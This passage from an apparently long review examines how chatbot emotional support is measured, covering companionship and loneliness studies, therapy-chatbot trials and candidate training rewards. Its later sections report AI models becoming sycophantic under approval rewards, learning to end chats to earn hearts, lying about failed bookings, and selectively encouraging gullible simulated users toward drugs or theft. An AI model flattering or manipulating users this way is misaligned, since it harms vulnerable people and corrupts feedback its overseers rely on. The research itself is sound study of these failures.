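The classifiers detect what people write, which is only a rough guide to what they need. "I couldn't cope without you" may be a line in a story, and a dependent user might talk mostly about everyday things such as dinner. Phang and colleagues checked each classifier against only a small set of examples, and they present the results as descriptions of overall patterns, not precise readings of individual chats. Long conversations are also more likely to be flagged by mistake, because the team's analysis of the trial flagged a whole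 conversation if it contained one flagged message. If a classifier wrongly flagged 2% of messages, it would flag about 18% of ten-message conversations and 64% of fifty-message ones. Phang and colleagues ran a separate analysis to adjust for this.

A short survey of both groups received 4,076 replies. Heavy users were slightly more likely to call ChatGPT a friend, to find it more comfortable than talking face to face, and to be upset by changes in its voice or personality. Only a minority in either group saw it as a friend or preferred it to people. But answering was optional, and the survey appeared only on the website, while voice mode was at first available only on phones, so people who often talked to ChatGPT on their phones might never have seen it.

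### Companionship on Character.AI

Companion apps attract more people who want a relationship with the chatbot. On Character.AI, users talk to invented characters, including romantic partners, mentors and therapists. *Interaction with AI Companions and Psychological Well-being* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) surveyed 1,131 American adult Character.AI users, 237 of whom also donated their chat histories. This is a different team from the Zhang and colleagues who built SAGE. The study has since appeared in *Nature Human Behaviour*.

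Only 11.8% of participants said companionship was their main reason for using the app, but 51.0% described their chatbot with words such as "friend" or "romantic partner". The team therefore measured companionship in three ways. They measured wellbeing with six questions about life satisfaction, good and bad feelings, loneliness, support and belonging.

| How the team identified companionship | Difference in wellbeing | Extra difference when use was one unit more intense |
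|---|---|---|
| Main reason for using the app | −0.48 | −0.31 |
| The person's own description of the chatbot | −0.32 | +0.01 |
| Share of companionship in donated chats | −0.27 | −0.13 |

Companionship was associated with lower wellbeing on all three measures. The first difference is about as large as the gap between single people and everyone else in the same analysis (−0.47), so it isn't trivial. In the last column, only the −0.31 is distinguishable from zero.

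Intense companionship users had about the same wellbeing as light ones. Among people who used the app mainly for something else, wellbeing was 0.30 higher for each unit of intensity. The −0.31 is how much that slope differed for companionship users, whose own slope was therefore close to zero (0.30 − 0.31 = −0.01). The gap between the groups widened with intensity because other intense users were doing better. The result for confiding is more worrying, because among people who named companionship as their main reason, those more willing to share personal matters with chatbots had lower wellbeing, by about 0.30 per unit. This pattern was not reliable when the team used people's own descriptions instead of their stated main reason.

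The intensity score measures attitudes toward chatbots as well as time spent using them. The supplement to the journal version, *Interaction with AI companions and psychological well-being* (2026), lists the score's seven questions. One is about minutes per day, and others are about whether people are proud to tell others that they use chatbots, feel out of touch without them, and would be sorry if they disappeared. Another is about how many chatbots they feel at ease discussing private matters with, and it closely resembles the question about friends in the table of questionnaires. A cheerful enthusiast and a dependent user could get the same score for different reasons, which may be why higher intensity was associated with higher wellbeing overall.

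Zhang and colleagues surveyed each person only once, so they can't show that anyone's wellbeing changed. They acknowledge that people with low wellbeing may be more likely to seek companionship from chatbots and to use them intensely. Stanford HAI is less careful in the university's own article on the study, *AI Companions May Worsen Loneliness for Vulnerable Users, Stanford Study Finds* (2026), which states that opening up to chatbots made some people feel worse.

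People in the survey with smaller social networks were more likely to use the app for companionship, but having a small network was associated with low wellbeing to about the same extent whether or not they used it that way. This is some evidence that companionship from a chatbot doesn't make up for having few friends.

### Replika users before and after they started

Following people from before they start using an app gives better evidence than a single survey. *Mental Health Impacts of AI Companions* (Yuan, Zhang and colleagues, 2025), a study led from Aalto University in Finland, did this with the Reddit posts of people who took up companion chatbots such as Replika. It compared changes in their language with changes in the language of similar Reddit users, who were matched to them as a control group but were not randomly assigned.

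After people started using chatbots, they expressed more emotion and grief and wrote more about other people, but they also wrote more about loneliness and suicidal thoughts. In 15 interviews, users described getting emotional validation and practising social situations, but also a risk of relying on the chatbot too much and withdrawing from people.

Matching accounts for steady differences between the groups, such as one being lonelier all along, but not for a bereavement that leads someone to download the app and write about grief in the same week. Words are also an uncertain sign of distress, since someone who has become more open may write more about loneliness without feeling lonelier.

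In a more favourable Replika study described by PsyPost, which included a comparison group, users reported less loneliness after one, three and five months. However, Guingrich and Graziano's randomised trial found no significant benefit.

### A chatbot, a fellow student or a journal

Li, Folk and colleagues (2026) reported the clearest experiment on loneliness in *Is a Random Human Peer Better Than a Highly Supportive Chatbot*. They randomly assigned 296 first-semester university students to one of three daily activities for two weeks: texting a fellow student they didn't know, texting a chatbot called Sam, or writing one sentence in a journal. All the students completed the UCLA Loneliness Scale before the study and on day 15.

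Sam ran on GPT-4o mini, a small model from 2024. *Texting a stranger works better to fight loneliness than talking to an AI chatbot* (Petrova, 2026) reports that the researchers instructed Sam to listen actively, validate emotions and show care without judging. That makes Sam fairly close to a validation-only supporter, although the instructions did not include taking the student's side in a quarrel.

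Loneliness fell by about 9% among students who texted a peer, but by only about 2% among those who texted the chatbot Sam or kept a journal. Students felt less negative after chatting with Sam than after journaling, and Sam expressed more empathy than the human partners did. A company that measured only mood or empathy would have concluded that Sam was working well.

UBC's *Texting with a stranger beats a chatbot at easing loneliness* (2026), the university's account of the trial, reports that students responded with more care to a person than to Sam, and suggests that caring for someone else may be part of what makes people feel less lonely. This explanation is plausible, but the trial didn't test it. The human partners also differed from Sam in other ways. Each pair met briefly in the laboratory before texting, and a fellow student can invite someone to a study group. A third of the students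 with human partners exchanged contact details at the end.

The questionnaire may also have favoured the human partners. Someone who has just made an acquaintance has a good reason to report lacking companionship less, while a student who enjoyed talking to Sam may not count a chatbot as a companion. That is reasonable if the aim is to measure connection with people, but it makes the scale a stricter test than asking whether students felt less alone while they chatted.

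Li and colleagues assigned the activities at random, so the result can't be due to lonelier students choosing the chatbot. The study's main limitation is that most of the students weren't very lonely and were surrounded by other new students. An isolated elderly person might have no peer to text, so the relevant comparison for them would be between Sam and nothing.

### Twelve months of chatbot use and loneliness

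Two weeks is too short to see whether chatbots gradually displace friends. *How Does Turning to AI for Companionship Predict Loneliness and Vice Versa?* (Folk and Dunn, 2026) surveyed 2,149 adults in Britain, the United States, Canada and Australia up to four times over a year. In each survey, 26 to 30% reported using chatbots for social purposes, which included seeking advice on life decisions as well as company.

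Repeated surveys let researchers check which change came first. When people's social use of chatbots went up, they tended to report more emotional isolation four months later, and a rise in isolation tended to be followed by more chatbot use, also four months later. In 404 Media's article, Folk describes both effects as small and about the same size, and cautions against calling the pattern a spiral.

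Chatbot use predicted greater isolation when isolation was measured with a single question about how emotionally isolated people felt. With a broader and more stable measure of social connection, feeling less connected still predicted more chatbot use, but chatbot use did not significantly predict feeling less connected. A single question is a noisy measure, though it may also detect a change that a broader score averages out.

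The time order makes simple reverse causation less likely to be the full explanation, but a third factor could still cause both changes. For example, a friendship that fades over several months might first lead someone to use a chatbot more and later leave them more isolated. Folk and Dunn asked about major events such as moves and break-ups, but such a gradual change wouldn't count as one. Hedrih (2026) reports in *Turning to chatbots when lonely may exacerbate feelings of loneliness, study finds* that only 979 people completed all four surveys. Folk and Dunn describe their analyses as exploratory and urge caution.

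### How OpenAI tests replies for emotional reliance

In October 2025, OpenAI announced that it would add emotional reliance to its standard safety tests for new models. It was looking for signs that someone was becoming attached to ChatGPT at the expense of their relationships, wellbeing or obligations. The company estimated that about 0.15% of users showed signs of heightened attachment in a given week. With over 800 million weekly users at the time, that would be more than a million people.

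The test scores the model's replies by having a judge model read difficult conversations in which the user seems reliant on the chatbot and mark whether each reply follows OpenAI's guidelines. In one published example, a user says they prefer talking to AI over real people. The approved kind of reply thanks them warmly but explains that the chatbot is meant to add to what people give them, not to replace it. An updated version of GPT-5 followed the guidelines in 97% of the test conversations, compared with 50% for the previous version.

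A model that only agreed with users would fail this test, because it would tell them that people are disappointing. But the test doesn't measure whether users become less reliant on the model. A model could give the approved reply whenever someone mentions loneliness and otherwise be so charming that they come back every night. In Kirk and colleagues' trial, a friendly manner was enough to increase separation distress, and a test of replies to users who are already attached would not detect that gradual effect. To measure it, OpenAI would have to randomly assign users to different versions and repeat the dependence questionnaire some weeks later.

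### Why neither high nor low use counts as success

Companies already record how long people talk and how many return (retention). Both are easy to collect and available for every user, so they are tempting measures of whether support is working. Longer conversations and returning users also bring in money, which gives a company a reason to interpret these numbers favorably.

Retention can be a useful but imperfect sign that an activity reduces loneliness. After Li and colleagues' trial ended, students with human partners were the most likely to keep texting, and texting a human was also the activity that had reduced loneliness. But students were more likely to keep talking to Sam than to keep writing in their journals, even though the two had done equally little for their loneliness. A company choosing between Sam and the journal by retention would have picked Sam and seen no benefit in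 loneliness.

Time spent with a chatbot is also hard to interpret. The man whose sister cancelled might talk to one every evening because it keeps agreeing with him and he keeps getting angry again, or he might do so for a week to prepare for a difficult phone call. The usage logs could look the same in both cases. When Liu, Pataranutaporn and Maes surveyed 404 regular users of companion chatbots, the amount of use did not directly predict loneliness. Personality, the size of people's social networks and problematic use were better predictors.

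Low use does not reliably indicate success, even though heavy use goes with worse outcomes in some of these studies. A user might stop after one conversation because he called his sister, because the chatbot insulted him, or because he switched to another app. Someone who is becoming severely depressed may stop using everything. If a company rewarded a model for short conversations and few return visits, the easiest way for the model to earn that reward would be to become curt or boring. That would reduce dependence, but it would also turn away people who have nobody else to talk to at night.

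Usage logs are more useful for deciding whom to survey. If someone's nightly use suddenly triples, a company could offer them a short survey on loneliness, sleep and time with friends. To find out whether the extra use is harmful, it could encourage a random half of these users to take a week's break, then give both halves the same questionnaire a month later.

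## Symptom scales in trials of therapy chatbots

Therapy researchers have long given people the same symptom questionnaires before treatment and again weeks or months later. Developers of therapy chatbots have adopted these questionnaires, often along with randomised trials. Unlike usage logs, symptom scores at least describe how the person has been.

### What the questionnaires ask

The PHQ-9 (Patient Health Questionnaire) measures depression with nine questions about how often, over the past two weeks, someone has had problems such as low mood, loss of interest, poor sleep or feeling like a failure. Each answer scores from 0 for "not at all" to 3 for "nearly every day", so totals run from 0 to 27. A total of 10 or more usually counts as at least moderate depression. The GAD-7 has seven similar questions about anxiety, and its totals run from 0 to 21. Online studies often use the PHQ-8,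 which drops the question about thoughts of death or self-harm.

Because the questions cover two weeks, one soothing conversation should barely change the answers, so scores on these scales are harder to improve than a rating at the end of a chat. But none of the questions is about other people. The man whose sister cancelled her visit could stop speaking to her for good and still have a low PHQ-9 score of 2.

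Symptoms can also ease while daily life stays as hard as before, so some researchers measure functioning separately. *Effectiveness of a Fully Automated Mobile Therapeutic Versus a General Chatbot* (Kuta, Novak and colleagues, 2026) used a scale that covers how much depression interferes with everyday activities. *The Well-Being Effects of Digital Mental Health Care* (Angelucci, Fábregas and Vazquez, 2026) counted the days people missed work.

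Researchers often measure the working alliance too, meaning the bond between client and therapist and their agreement on the goals of therapy and how to reach them. In human therapy, clients who report a stronger alliance tend to improve more, with a correlation of about 0.28 in a 2018 meta-analysis by Christoph Flückiger and colleagues. People also report an alliance with software. In *Evaluating the Therapeutic Alliance With a Free-Text CBT Conversational Agent (Wysa)* (2022), Beatty, Malik and colleagues surveyed 1,205 users of the chatbot Wysa within five days of installation and found an average alliance score of 3.64 out of 5. The average was higher three days later, but only 226 people answered again, and those who disliked Wysa had probably left.

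A supporter that only validates could score very well on this measure, because it would offer a warm bond and agree with any goal the client proposed. If the man's goal was to get through the birthday without seeing his sister, the supporter would fully agree with it.

### When a change is larger than noise

A person's score varies a little even if their symptoms haven't changed, for instance because they interpret a question differently the second time. In 1991 the psychologists Neil Jacobson and Paula Truax popularised a way to check whether one person's change is larger than this noise:

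reliable change index = (second score − first score) / standard error of the difference

standard error of the difference = standard deviation × √(2 × (1 − reliability))

Reliability runs from 0 to 1 and reflects how consistently the questionnaire measures. Noise alone would produce an index above 1.96 or below −1.96 less than 5% of the time.

*Attachment, loneliness, and social support as moderators of conversational AI–based mental health* (Shoshani, Gurfinkel and colleagues, 2026) reports a PHQ-9 standard deviation of 5.16 among distressed Israeli students. If we assume that figure and a reliability of 0.87, as in Kuta and colleagues' trial, the standard error of the difference is 5.16 × √0.26, or 2.63 points. A fall from 14 to 9 gives an index of −1.90, just short of the cutoff, and a fall from 14 to 8 gives −2.28, so the threshold is six whole points. England's public talking-therapy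 service uses the same threshold.

The person who went from 14 to 9 dropped below the usual cut-off of 10 without a reliable change, as would someone who went from 10 to 9. Counting how many people cross the cut-off can therefore overstate recovery unless researchers also require a reliable change. Even a reliable change may not be due to the treatment, because the index only rules out noise in the questionnaire.

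### Woebot, Therabot and two newer chatbots

*Delivering Cognitive Behavior Therapy to Young Adults With Symptoms of Depression* (Fitzpatrick, Darcy and Vierhile, 2017) reports the first randomised trial of a mental health chatbot, which assigned 70 students to either two weeks with Woebot or an e-book about depression. Woebot taught cognitive behavioural therapy (CBT), in which people learn to question unhelpful thoughts and change their habits. According to *Clinical Efficacy, Therapeutic Mechanisms, and Implementation Features of Cognitive Behavioral Therapy–Based Chatbots*, depression fell more with Woebot, by about 0.44 standard deviations, but anxiety did not. *Digital Conversational Agents for the Mental Health of Treatment-Seeking Youth* describes a later trial in which four weeks of Woebot reduced depression about as well as a clinician-led CBT group.

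Woebot's replies were mostly written in advance. Its company shut the app down in June 2025, and its founder, Alison Darcy, blamed the cost of meeting US regulators' requirements and the regulators' lack of a clear approach to large language models.

Therabot, from Dartmouth College, generates its own replies. Michael Heinz and colleagues published a trial of it in *NEJM AI* in 2025. According to the National Elf Service's *GenAI chatbots can treat clinical level mental health symptoms*, they recruited 210 adults who had clinically significant depression or anxiety or were at high risk of an eating disorder. For four weeks, 106 used Therabot with daily prompts and 104 were on a waiting list. Only seven people dropped out over eight weeks.

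Two trials from 2026 had an active control, a comparison group that also received some kind of support. Shoshani and colleagues randomly assigned 977 students to 12 weeks with a chatbot called Kai, face-to-face group therapy or a waiting list. Kuta and colleagues assigned 147 adults to a therapy chatbot called ChatMind, ordinary ChatGPT or no support for three weeks. The table shows average changes in PHQ-9 scores, where a negative number is an improvement. The ChatMind figures are estimates from a statistical model.

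| Trial | Change with the therapy chatbot | Change in the comparison group | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Therabot, 4 weeks | −6.13 | Waiting list: −2.63 | −3.50 |
| Therabot, 8 weeks | −7.93 | Waiting list: −4.22 | −3.71 |
| Kai, 12 weeks | −0.92 | Waiting list: +0.99 | −1.91 |
| Kai, 12 weeks | −0.92 | Group therapy: −0.27 | −0.65 |
| ChatMind, 3 weeks | −2.03 | No support: +0.64 | −2.67 |
| ChatMind, 3 weeks | −2.03 | ChatGPT: −1.83 | −0.19 |

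Therabot's results are the most impressive. Its users' anxiety also improved by about 0.8 standard deviations more than that of people on the waiting list. But by week eight, people on the waiting list had improved by more than half as much as Therabot users. Heinz and colleagues treat a fall of five points on the PHQ-9 as clinically meaningful. The Therabot group's scores fell by more than that, but its advantage over the waiting list was less than five points. That advantage was still larger than the 3.3 points that Kuta and colleagues cite as the smallest difference that matters to patients, while ChatMind's advantage over no support was smaller.

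In the Therabot trial, staff supervised the chatbot. They checked its messages after it sent them and stepped in 15 times over safety and 13 times to correct a bad reply. Participants could keep using Therabot after the first four weeks, so the eight-week results don't show how long the benefit lasts after people stop using it.

Participants rated their alliance with Therabot about as highly as outpatients rate theirs with human therapists. Dartmouth's *First Therapy Chatbot Trial Yields Mental Health Benefits* (2025) presents this as trust comparable to what people have in a professional. However, the outpatient ratings came from other research, and people may expect less of an app than of a therapist when they answer the same questions.

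### Control groups that get worse

About half of Kai's advantage over the waiting list arose because the students who were waiting became more depressed. The trial took place in Israel in 2025, and that year's war with Iran may have contributed. People on a waiting list may also put off seeking other help because they expect treatment soon, which would make any chatbot look better than it is. Kai's clearest advantage over group therapy was in anxiety, but anxiety rose as much in the therapy groups as on the waiting list, so group therapy was a rather weak comparison in this trial.

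Preventing a decline is still a benefit. In *AI for Proactive Mental Health*, Cachia, Zhao and colleagues (2026) call this "buffering" and call a rise above the starting level "boosting". For six weeks of the autumn term, they gave about half of 486 undergraduates at three US institutions access to Flourish, an app whose chatbot suggests activities such as keeping a journal or complimenting someone. The other students were on a waiting list.

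Belonging and resilience rose among students who had the app and stayed about the same among those who didn't (a boosting effect). Mindfulness held steady among students with the app and fell among the others (a buffering effect). Loneliness fell in both groups, but faster with the app. Without a control group, the researchers would have missed the benefit for mindfulness and credited the app with the entire fall in loneliness.

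The effects were small. Positive feelings were 0.33 standard deviations higher than in the control group at week six, and most of the other benefits only just reached statistical significance. There was no detectable effect on depression, anxiety or stress. Two of the researchers work for the company that makes Flourish. A third, Julian De Freitas, who studied how Replika users reacted to updates, advises the company and holds shares in it.

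Cachia and colleagues attribute the lack of an effect on symptoms partly to the fact that the students weren't patients. Clinical scales leave healthy people little room to improve. Someone who starts at 5 on the PHQ-9 can't show the six-point drop that counts as a reliable improvement, even if every symptom disappears. A company that tested an ordinary chatbot on ordinary users with this scale could find no effect even if the chatbot was useful to them.

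### A pilot without a control group

In *User Experience and Early Clinical Outcomes of a Mental Wellness Chatbot*, Graupensperger, Ward and colleagues tested an early chatbot made by their employer, Spring Health, in late 2025. They recruited 125 adults with at least mild symptoms and paid them $50 a week if they used it for an hour. Among those with depressive symptoms at the start, the average PHQ-8 score fell from 10.14 to 8.84 in two weeks, a drop of 0.32 standard deviations. Anxiety fell by the same standardised amount.

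That drop is slightly smaller than the 0.37 improvement in waiting-list groups across trials of therapy for depression, although those groups probably waited longer than two weeks. Graupensperger and colleagues acknowledge that regression to the mean could explain some of the improvement, but they argue that it still looks larger than the usual improvement on a waiting list, especially for people with severe symptoms. Their model predicts a fall of about 1.2 points for someone who starts at 10 and 3.4 points for someone who starts at 15.

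But regression to the mean produces the same pattern. If people average 5 and scores two weeks apart correlate at 0.7, someone who starts at 10 should fall by 1.5 points without any chatbot, and someone who starts at 15 should fall by 3. The pilot is better evidence of what users thought of the chatbot. Many found it repetitive, and only about 40% agreed that its replies were helpful for their mental health.

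Symptoms can also fall on average even when many users don't improve. Hull, Zhang and colleagues (2025) followed 305 users of the therapy chatbot Ash, again without a control group. Symptoms fell substantially on average (0.93 and 0.79 standard deviations on the two main scales), but 57% of users were in a group that didn't respond.

### Pooled results and longer follow-ups

*The effectiveness of AI-based cognitive behavioral therapy chatbots for anxiety and depression* (Yuan, Dong and colleagues, 2026) pooled ten randomised trials with 1,301 participants. (This is a different team from the Yuan and colleagues who studied Replika users.) Depression was 0.40 standard deviations lower in the chatbot groups than in the control groups, but anxiety was practically the same in both. Results varied so much between trials that the true effect on depression in a similar new trial could plausibly range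 from a very large benefit (1.09 standard deviations) to a small harm (0.30).

Only two of the ten chatbots generated their own replies, and Therabot was not among them, so this average is weak evidence about current models. *The Effectiveness of AI Chatbots in Alleviating Mental Distress* found a similar average effect on depression in young people (0.43), but the estimate for generative chatbots alone was too uncertain to distinguish from zero.

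In Yuan and colleagues' analysis, chatbots had a smaller effect when compared with a waiting list (0.19) than with a book (0.53), although one would expect the largest effect against a waiting list. Other differences between the trials may explain this. The largest waiting-list trial, in Malawi, found almost no effect, while four of the five book trials involved students or other young people, who benefited more in general.

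Few trials have long follow-ups. *AI Safety Training Can be Clinically Harmful* (2026) cites a 2024 meta-analysis that found no substantial effect on depression or anxiety after three months. Angelucci and colleagues got a better result with Mindsurf, an app that combines a CBT chatbot with a mood diary and guided exercises. They gave half of 1,964 distressed Mexican women the app immediately and the rest after six months. Depression was 0.31 standard deviations lower with the app after one month and still 0.27 lower after six. Women with the app also missed 16% fewer days of work.

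By the end, only about a tenth of the women with access still used Mindsurf. Extending access from three months to six increased use but brought no further benefit. Angelucci and colleagues think the women learned habits early on, such as sleep routines and breathing exercises, and kept them up without the app. The trial can't show how much the conversations contributed compared with the diary and exercises.

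Dropout can distort any of these results, since people a chatbot doesn't help have less reason to fill in the last questionnaire. Only 64% of the students in the Kai trial completed the three-month follow-up. For the ChatMind trial, the text of Kuta and colleagues' paper implies that 63% of participants completed the final survey, but its table of participants implies 48%. People who liked AI to begin with were more likely to stay.

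Participants also knew whether they had a chatbot, and they rated their own symptoms, so hope or politeness could have affected the scores. Angelucci and colleagues checked for this by telling a random subset of women what the study was expected to find. This did not increase the effect, which is reassuring, but the women may still have felt better partly because they expected to.

### Could validation alone lower the score?

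None of these trials tested a chatbot that only comforts and agrees. The ChatMind trial came fairly close, because its ChatGPT group simply talked about whatever was bothering them. Their depression fell almost as much as that of the ChatMind group, which received a structured therapy that steers people towards small practical steps. But the trial was too small to show that the two chatbots were equally good, since its results are compatible with either being better by more than two points. ChatGPT also gives advice, so the trial didn't isolate the effect of comfort.

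An earlier trial, reported in *Mental Health Chatbot for Young Adults With Depressive Symptoms* (He, Yang and colleagues, 2022), compared a CBT chatbot called XiaoE with an e-book and with Xiaoai, a general voice assistant. Depression fell more with XiaoE than with either. However, a voice assistant from 2022 was bad at listening to people, so a modern chatbot that was good at comforting them might have done better than Xiaoai.

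In the Spring Health pilot, people who felt heard and validated tended to have a stronger alliance with the chatbot, but feeling this way had no detectable link with improvement in symptoms. Symptoms tended to improve more in people whose first impression was that the chatbot understood their needs (correlation 0.22) or gave personalised replies (0.29). The pilot was too small to be confident that these impressions mattered more than feeling validated.

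Alliance scores don't settle the question either. *Efficacy of a Conversational AI Agent for Psychiatric Symptoms* (Shoshani, Gurfinkel and colleagues), a second paper on what appears to be the same Kai trial, found that students who reported a stronger alliance also improved more. The alliance may have helped them, but students who were getting better for other reasons may also have thought more highly of Kai.

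The strongest evidence comes from human therapy. In non-directive supportive therapy, the therapist listens, reflects the client's feelings and shows empathy, but teaches no techniques. A 2012 meta-analysis by Pim Cuijpers and colleagues pooled 31 trials of this therapy for depression. Clients improved by 0.58 standard deviations more than control groups and 0.20 less than clients in other therapies. The difference from other therapies was no longer significant after the team adjusted for researchers who favoured the other therapy.

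A validation-only supporter could probably lower depression scores, at least in people who are already depressed. The PHQ-9 is a stricter test than a mood rating, but a good result on it wouldn't prove that a chatbot does more than comfort people. The effect of endorsement on symptoms is less clear, because supportive therapists aren't supposed to tell a client, for example, that her sister is selfish.

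### Therapists who see their clients' scores

In most trials, only the researchers use the scores. The closest human precedent for a supporter that learns from outcomes is routine outcome monitoring, in which therapists see the scores during treatment. Clients fill in a short questionnaire before each session, and software compares their progress with that of earlier clients who started at a similar level. If a client is doing worse than expected, the software alerts the therapist, who can ask what is wrong and change the approach.

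Therapists need such warnings because they are bad at noticing when therapy is failing. In a 2005 study by Corinne Hannan and colleagues, therapists predicted that 3 of 550 clients would be worse off by the end of treatment. Forty were, and the therapists had identified only one of them.

The measured benefit of monitoring is small. A 2021 meta-analysis of 58 studies by Kim de Jong and colleagues found that clients whose therapists received feedback improved by an extra 0.15 standard deviations, or 0.17 among clients who were doing worse than expected. Clients whose therapists received feedback were also slightly less likely to drop out. A 2016 Cochrane review found an even smaller difference of 0.07, which could be due to chance. Therapists can see from a poor score that something is wrong but not what to do about it, and some pay little attention to the scores.

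Feedback of this kind mainly helps a therapist adjust the treatment of the client who gave the answers. It is less clear that therapists learn from outcomes in ways that help later clients. Simon Goldberg and colleagues followed 170 therapists for an average of nearly five years and reported in 2016 that clients' results got very slightly worse as their therapists gained experience. Therapists treat relatively few people a year, all with different problems, so it is hard for them to tell which of their habits are helping.

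## Which measures could serve as training rewards

Unlike a therapist, a large chatbot company could follow up with thousands of people in a week. To train a model on their answers, the company would have to convert them into a reward score. This is riskier than only recording a score in a trial, because training changes the model in whatever way raises the score.

### The measures side by side

The costs in the table are rough and leave out recruitment and staff. They assume that raters earn £12 an hour, the rate Kirk, Liu and colleagues (2026) paid people to compare chatbots in *PRISM-X*. Those sessions averaged 52 minutes and produced about 128 judgements per person, so each judgement cost roughly 8p. Hardly anyone has tested a supporter that only validates, so the fourth column is a guess based on the closest studies.

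| Measure | Who rates it, and when | Cost per label | Likely score of a validation-only supporter | Another way to raise the score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fall in distress | Seeker, before and after the chat | About 10p | High | Steer away from painful subjects |
| Stars, thumbs or hearts | Seeker, during the chat | Free from users, pence in a study | High | Flatter people |
| Simulated user's mood | Language model, every turn | Computing time | High if the user wants comfort, otherwise low | Use phrases that the simulator likes |
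| Low Endorse score | Judge model, every reply | Computing time | Poor | Never take the user's side, even when it is right |
| Rubric for comfort, understanding and agency | Judge model, every reply | Computing time | Low to middling | Sound insightful |
| Willingness to repair | Seeker, end of the chat | About 10p | Low | Blame every user |
| Advice followed | Seeker, weeks later | About 20p | Fairly high | Recommend what the person already plans |
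| Wellbeing | Seeker, weeks later | £1 to £2 | Unknown | Lose touch with unhappy users |
| Symptoms | Seeker, weeks later | About 50p | Middling, at least in depressed people | Lose touch with people who don't improve |
| Loneliness | Seeker, weeks later | About 50p | Probably poor | Become the companion the user counts |
| Low emotional dependence | Seeker, weeks later | About 50p | Unknown, poor if it is also charming | Be curt |
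| Return visits | Usage logs, days to weeks later | Free | Probably high | Be habit-forming |

Most of the measures that are easy to collect reward a model for validating the user. Most of the others are slow, or a model can satisfy them by being disagreeable. The Endorse score comes closest to avoiding these problems, since a judge model can apply it to every reply and a supporter that always takes the user's side scores badly. But it can't be a reward on its own, because it only penalises, and an empty reply would get a perfect score.

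### Training on users' approval

In April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o and began withdrawing it within days. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the new version flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse.

The update had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, along with changes to memory and fresher data. Each change had looked good when OpenAI tested it separately, but the company believes that together they weakened its main reward, which had been limiting sycophancy. Its usual evaluations looked good, and users in a small live test liked the model. Some expert testers said the model felt slightly off, but OpenAI had no pre-release test for sycophancy and released the update.

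OpenAI's early explanation of its own mistake includes no figures. The company didn't report on a version trained without the thumbs data, so it is unclear how much of the change came from that reward. The problem with the testing is clearer, because users' approval was part of both the reward and the test. The test was therefore unlikely to catch a model that had learned to seek approval.

OpenAI said in *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, its first post on the subject, that it had focused too much on short-term feedback and would now give heavy weight to long-term satisfaction. Rewarding long-term satisfaction should help with flattery that people tire of, as they partly tired of a friendly manner in the month-long trial of relationship-seeking AI. But it may not help when someone stays satisfied for years with a chatbot that always takes their side.

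*Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (Han, Chen and colleagues, 2025) reports a similar experiment at Meta, which used the hearts that people leave on messages from the company's chatbot. Only about one message in a thousand gets a heart, so the team trained a model to predict which replies would get one. They then trained three versions of a Llama model, giving predicted hearts a weight of 0, 0.1 or 0.3 alongside fixed weights for helpfulness and safety.

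In a live test with at least a million prompts per version, the lower weight increased hearts by 9.7% and the higher one by 28%. The largest increases were in role-play, relationship support and companionship. But helpfulness scores fell by 4% and 16%, and both versions were about half as likely to end a reply with a question. Some of those questions were only polite offers of more help, but a model that learns to drop them may also stop asking useful questions, such as why the man's sister cancelled.

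The version with the higher weight also said "bye" about four times as often as the one trained without hearts, sometimes in consecutive turns. People tend to leave a heart when a chat is ending, so the model had learned to end chats.

Training on approval rewards more than flattery. In PRISM-X, Kirk and colleagues trained a small Llama model on ratings that 1,500 people in 75 countries had given to chatbot replies. They made one version that adapted to each person and one that didn't. Two years later, 530 of the raters compared these versions with the original model without knowing which was which, and they preferred both trained versions to the original.

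A judge model scored the trained versions about half a point higher on a ten-point scale for sycophancy and 0.6 points higher for relationship-seeking, but also half a point higher for specificity. Specificity was most strongly linked to people's ratings. After adjusting for length, each extra point of specificity was associated with a rating 4.9 points higher out of 100, compared with 2.3 for sycophancy. A company that stopped using approval altogether would therefore reduce flattery but also lose some useful information.

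### Models that learned whom to exploit

Even if most people reward good advice, a model can learn to treat the rest differently. *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (Williams, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) showed this with simulated users. In therapy-like chats, these users described a temptation, such as taking drugs or stealing, and gave good ratings if the chatbot encouraged them. Llama 3 8B gave almost entirely safe advice at first, but within a few rounds of training it was encouraging these users.

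The team then changed the simulated users so that only 2% rewarded encouragement and the rest rewarded sound advice. Background notes described the 2% as gullible or too dependent on the chatbot. The model learned to encourage those users while giving everyone else sound advice, and the results held even when the notes didn't call anyone gullible. On standard tests for sycophancy, this model scored no worse than before training.

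Adding ordinary safety examples to the training data did little to reduce the harm, even when they made up 75% of the data, though it improved the model's scores on safety tests. Using a judge model to filter out harmful conversations often helped. But when a ticket-booking chatbot was trained on the filtered data, it stopped lying about failed bookings and learned to talk people out of booking instead.

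Williams and colleagues designed the simulated users to reward harmful replies, so the experiment can't show how many real people would. It does show that training can teach a model to give such replies if a few users reward them.

In *Safety Training Modulates Harmful Misalignment Under On-Policy RL*, Eshuijs, Wang and Fokkens (2026) later extended these experiments to 11 language models with 0.5 to 14 billion parameters. Half of their simulated users rewarded harmful replies. In one example, an aspiring model asks whether to start smoking to stay thin, and the trained chatbot replies that she'd be a fool not to try. They measured how much more a chatbot encouraged users who rewarded harmful replies than it encouraged cautious users.

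Larger models exploited users less in therapy chats (a rank correlation of −0.84 between size and exploitation) but more in general advice and political chats (0.81 and 0.72). Telling the advice chatbot that it was a therapist removed the link between size and harm. Larger models did less harm, as in the therapy chats, only when the researchers also removed differences in writing style, which larger models seem to use to identify people looking for approval.

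The protection in therapy chats came from earlier safety training, since two 7-billion-parameter models without it behaved about as badly as the smallest chat models. The training method may also matter. Eshuijs and colleagues compared a handful of replies to the same message, so a model could only learn from what it already tended to write. Williams and colleagues picked the best and worst of 160 conversations, which makes a rare harmful reply more likely to enter the training data.

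These models are small and old, and all of them were trained with simulated users. But someone complaining about his sister may not ask the chatbot to act as a therapist. In that case, the closer comparison is the advice setting, where larger models did worse.

### Three rewards for what happens later

Anderson and colleagues argue that companies should offer at least one optional mode trained for long-term wellbeing. Their paper, from the 2026 machine learning conference ICML, proposes three rewards with very different costs but reports no experiments.

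The easiest reward to implement is a score for each reply, based on behaviours that psychologists link to wellbeing. Examples include helping someone live with uncertainty instead of settling it too soon, inviting them to consider another person's view, and comforting them without implying agreement. Chi and colleagues' rubric already covers much of this.

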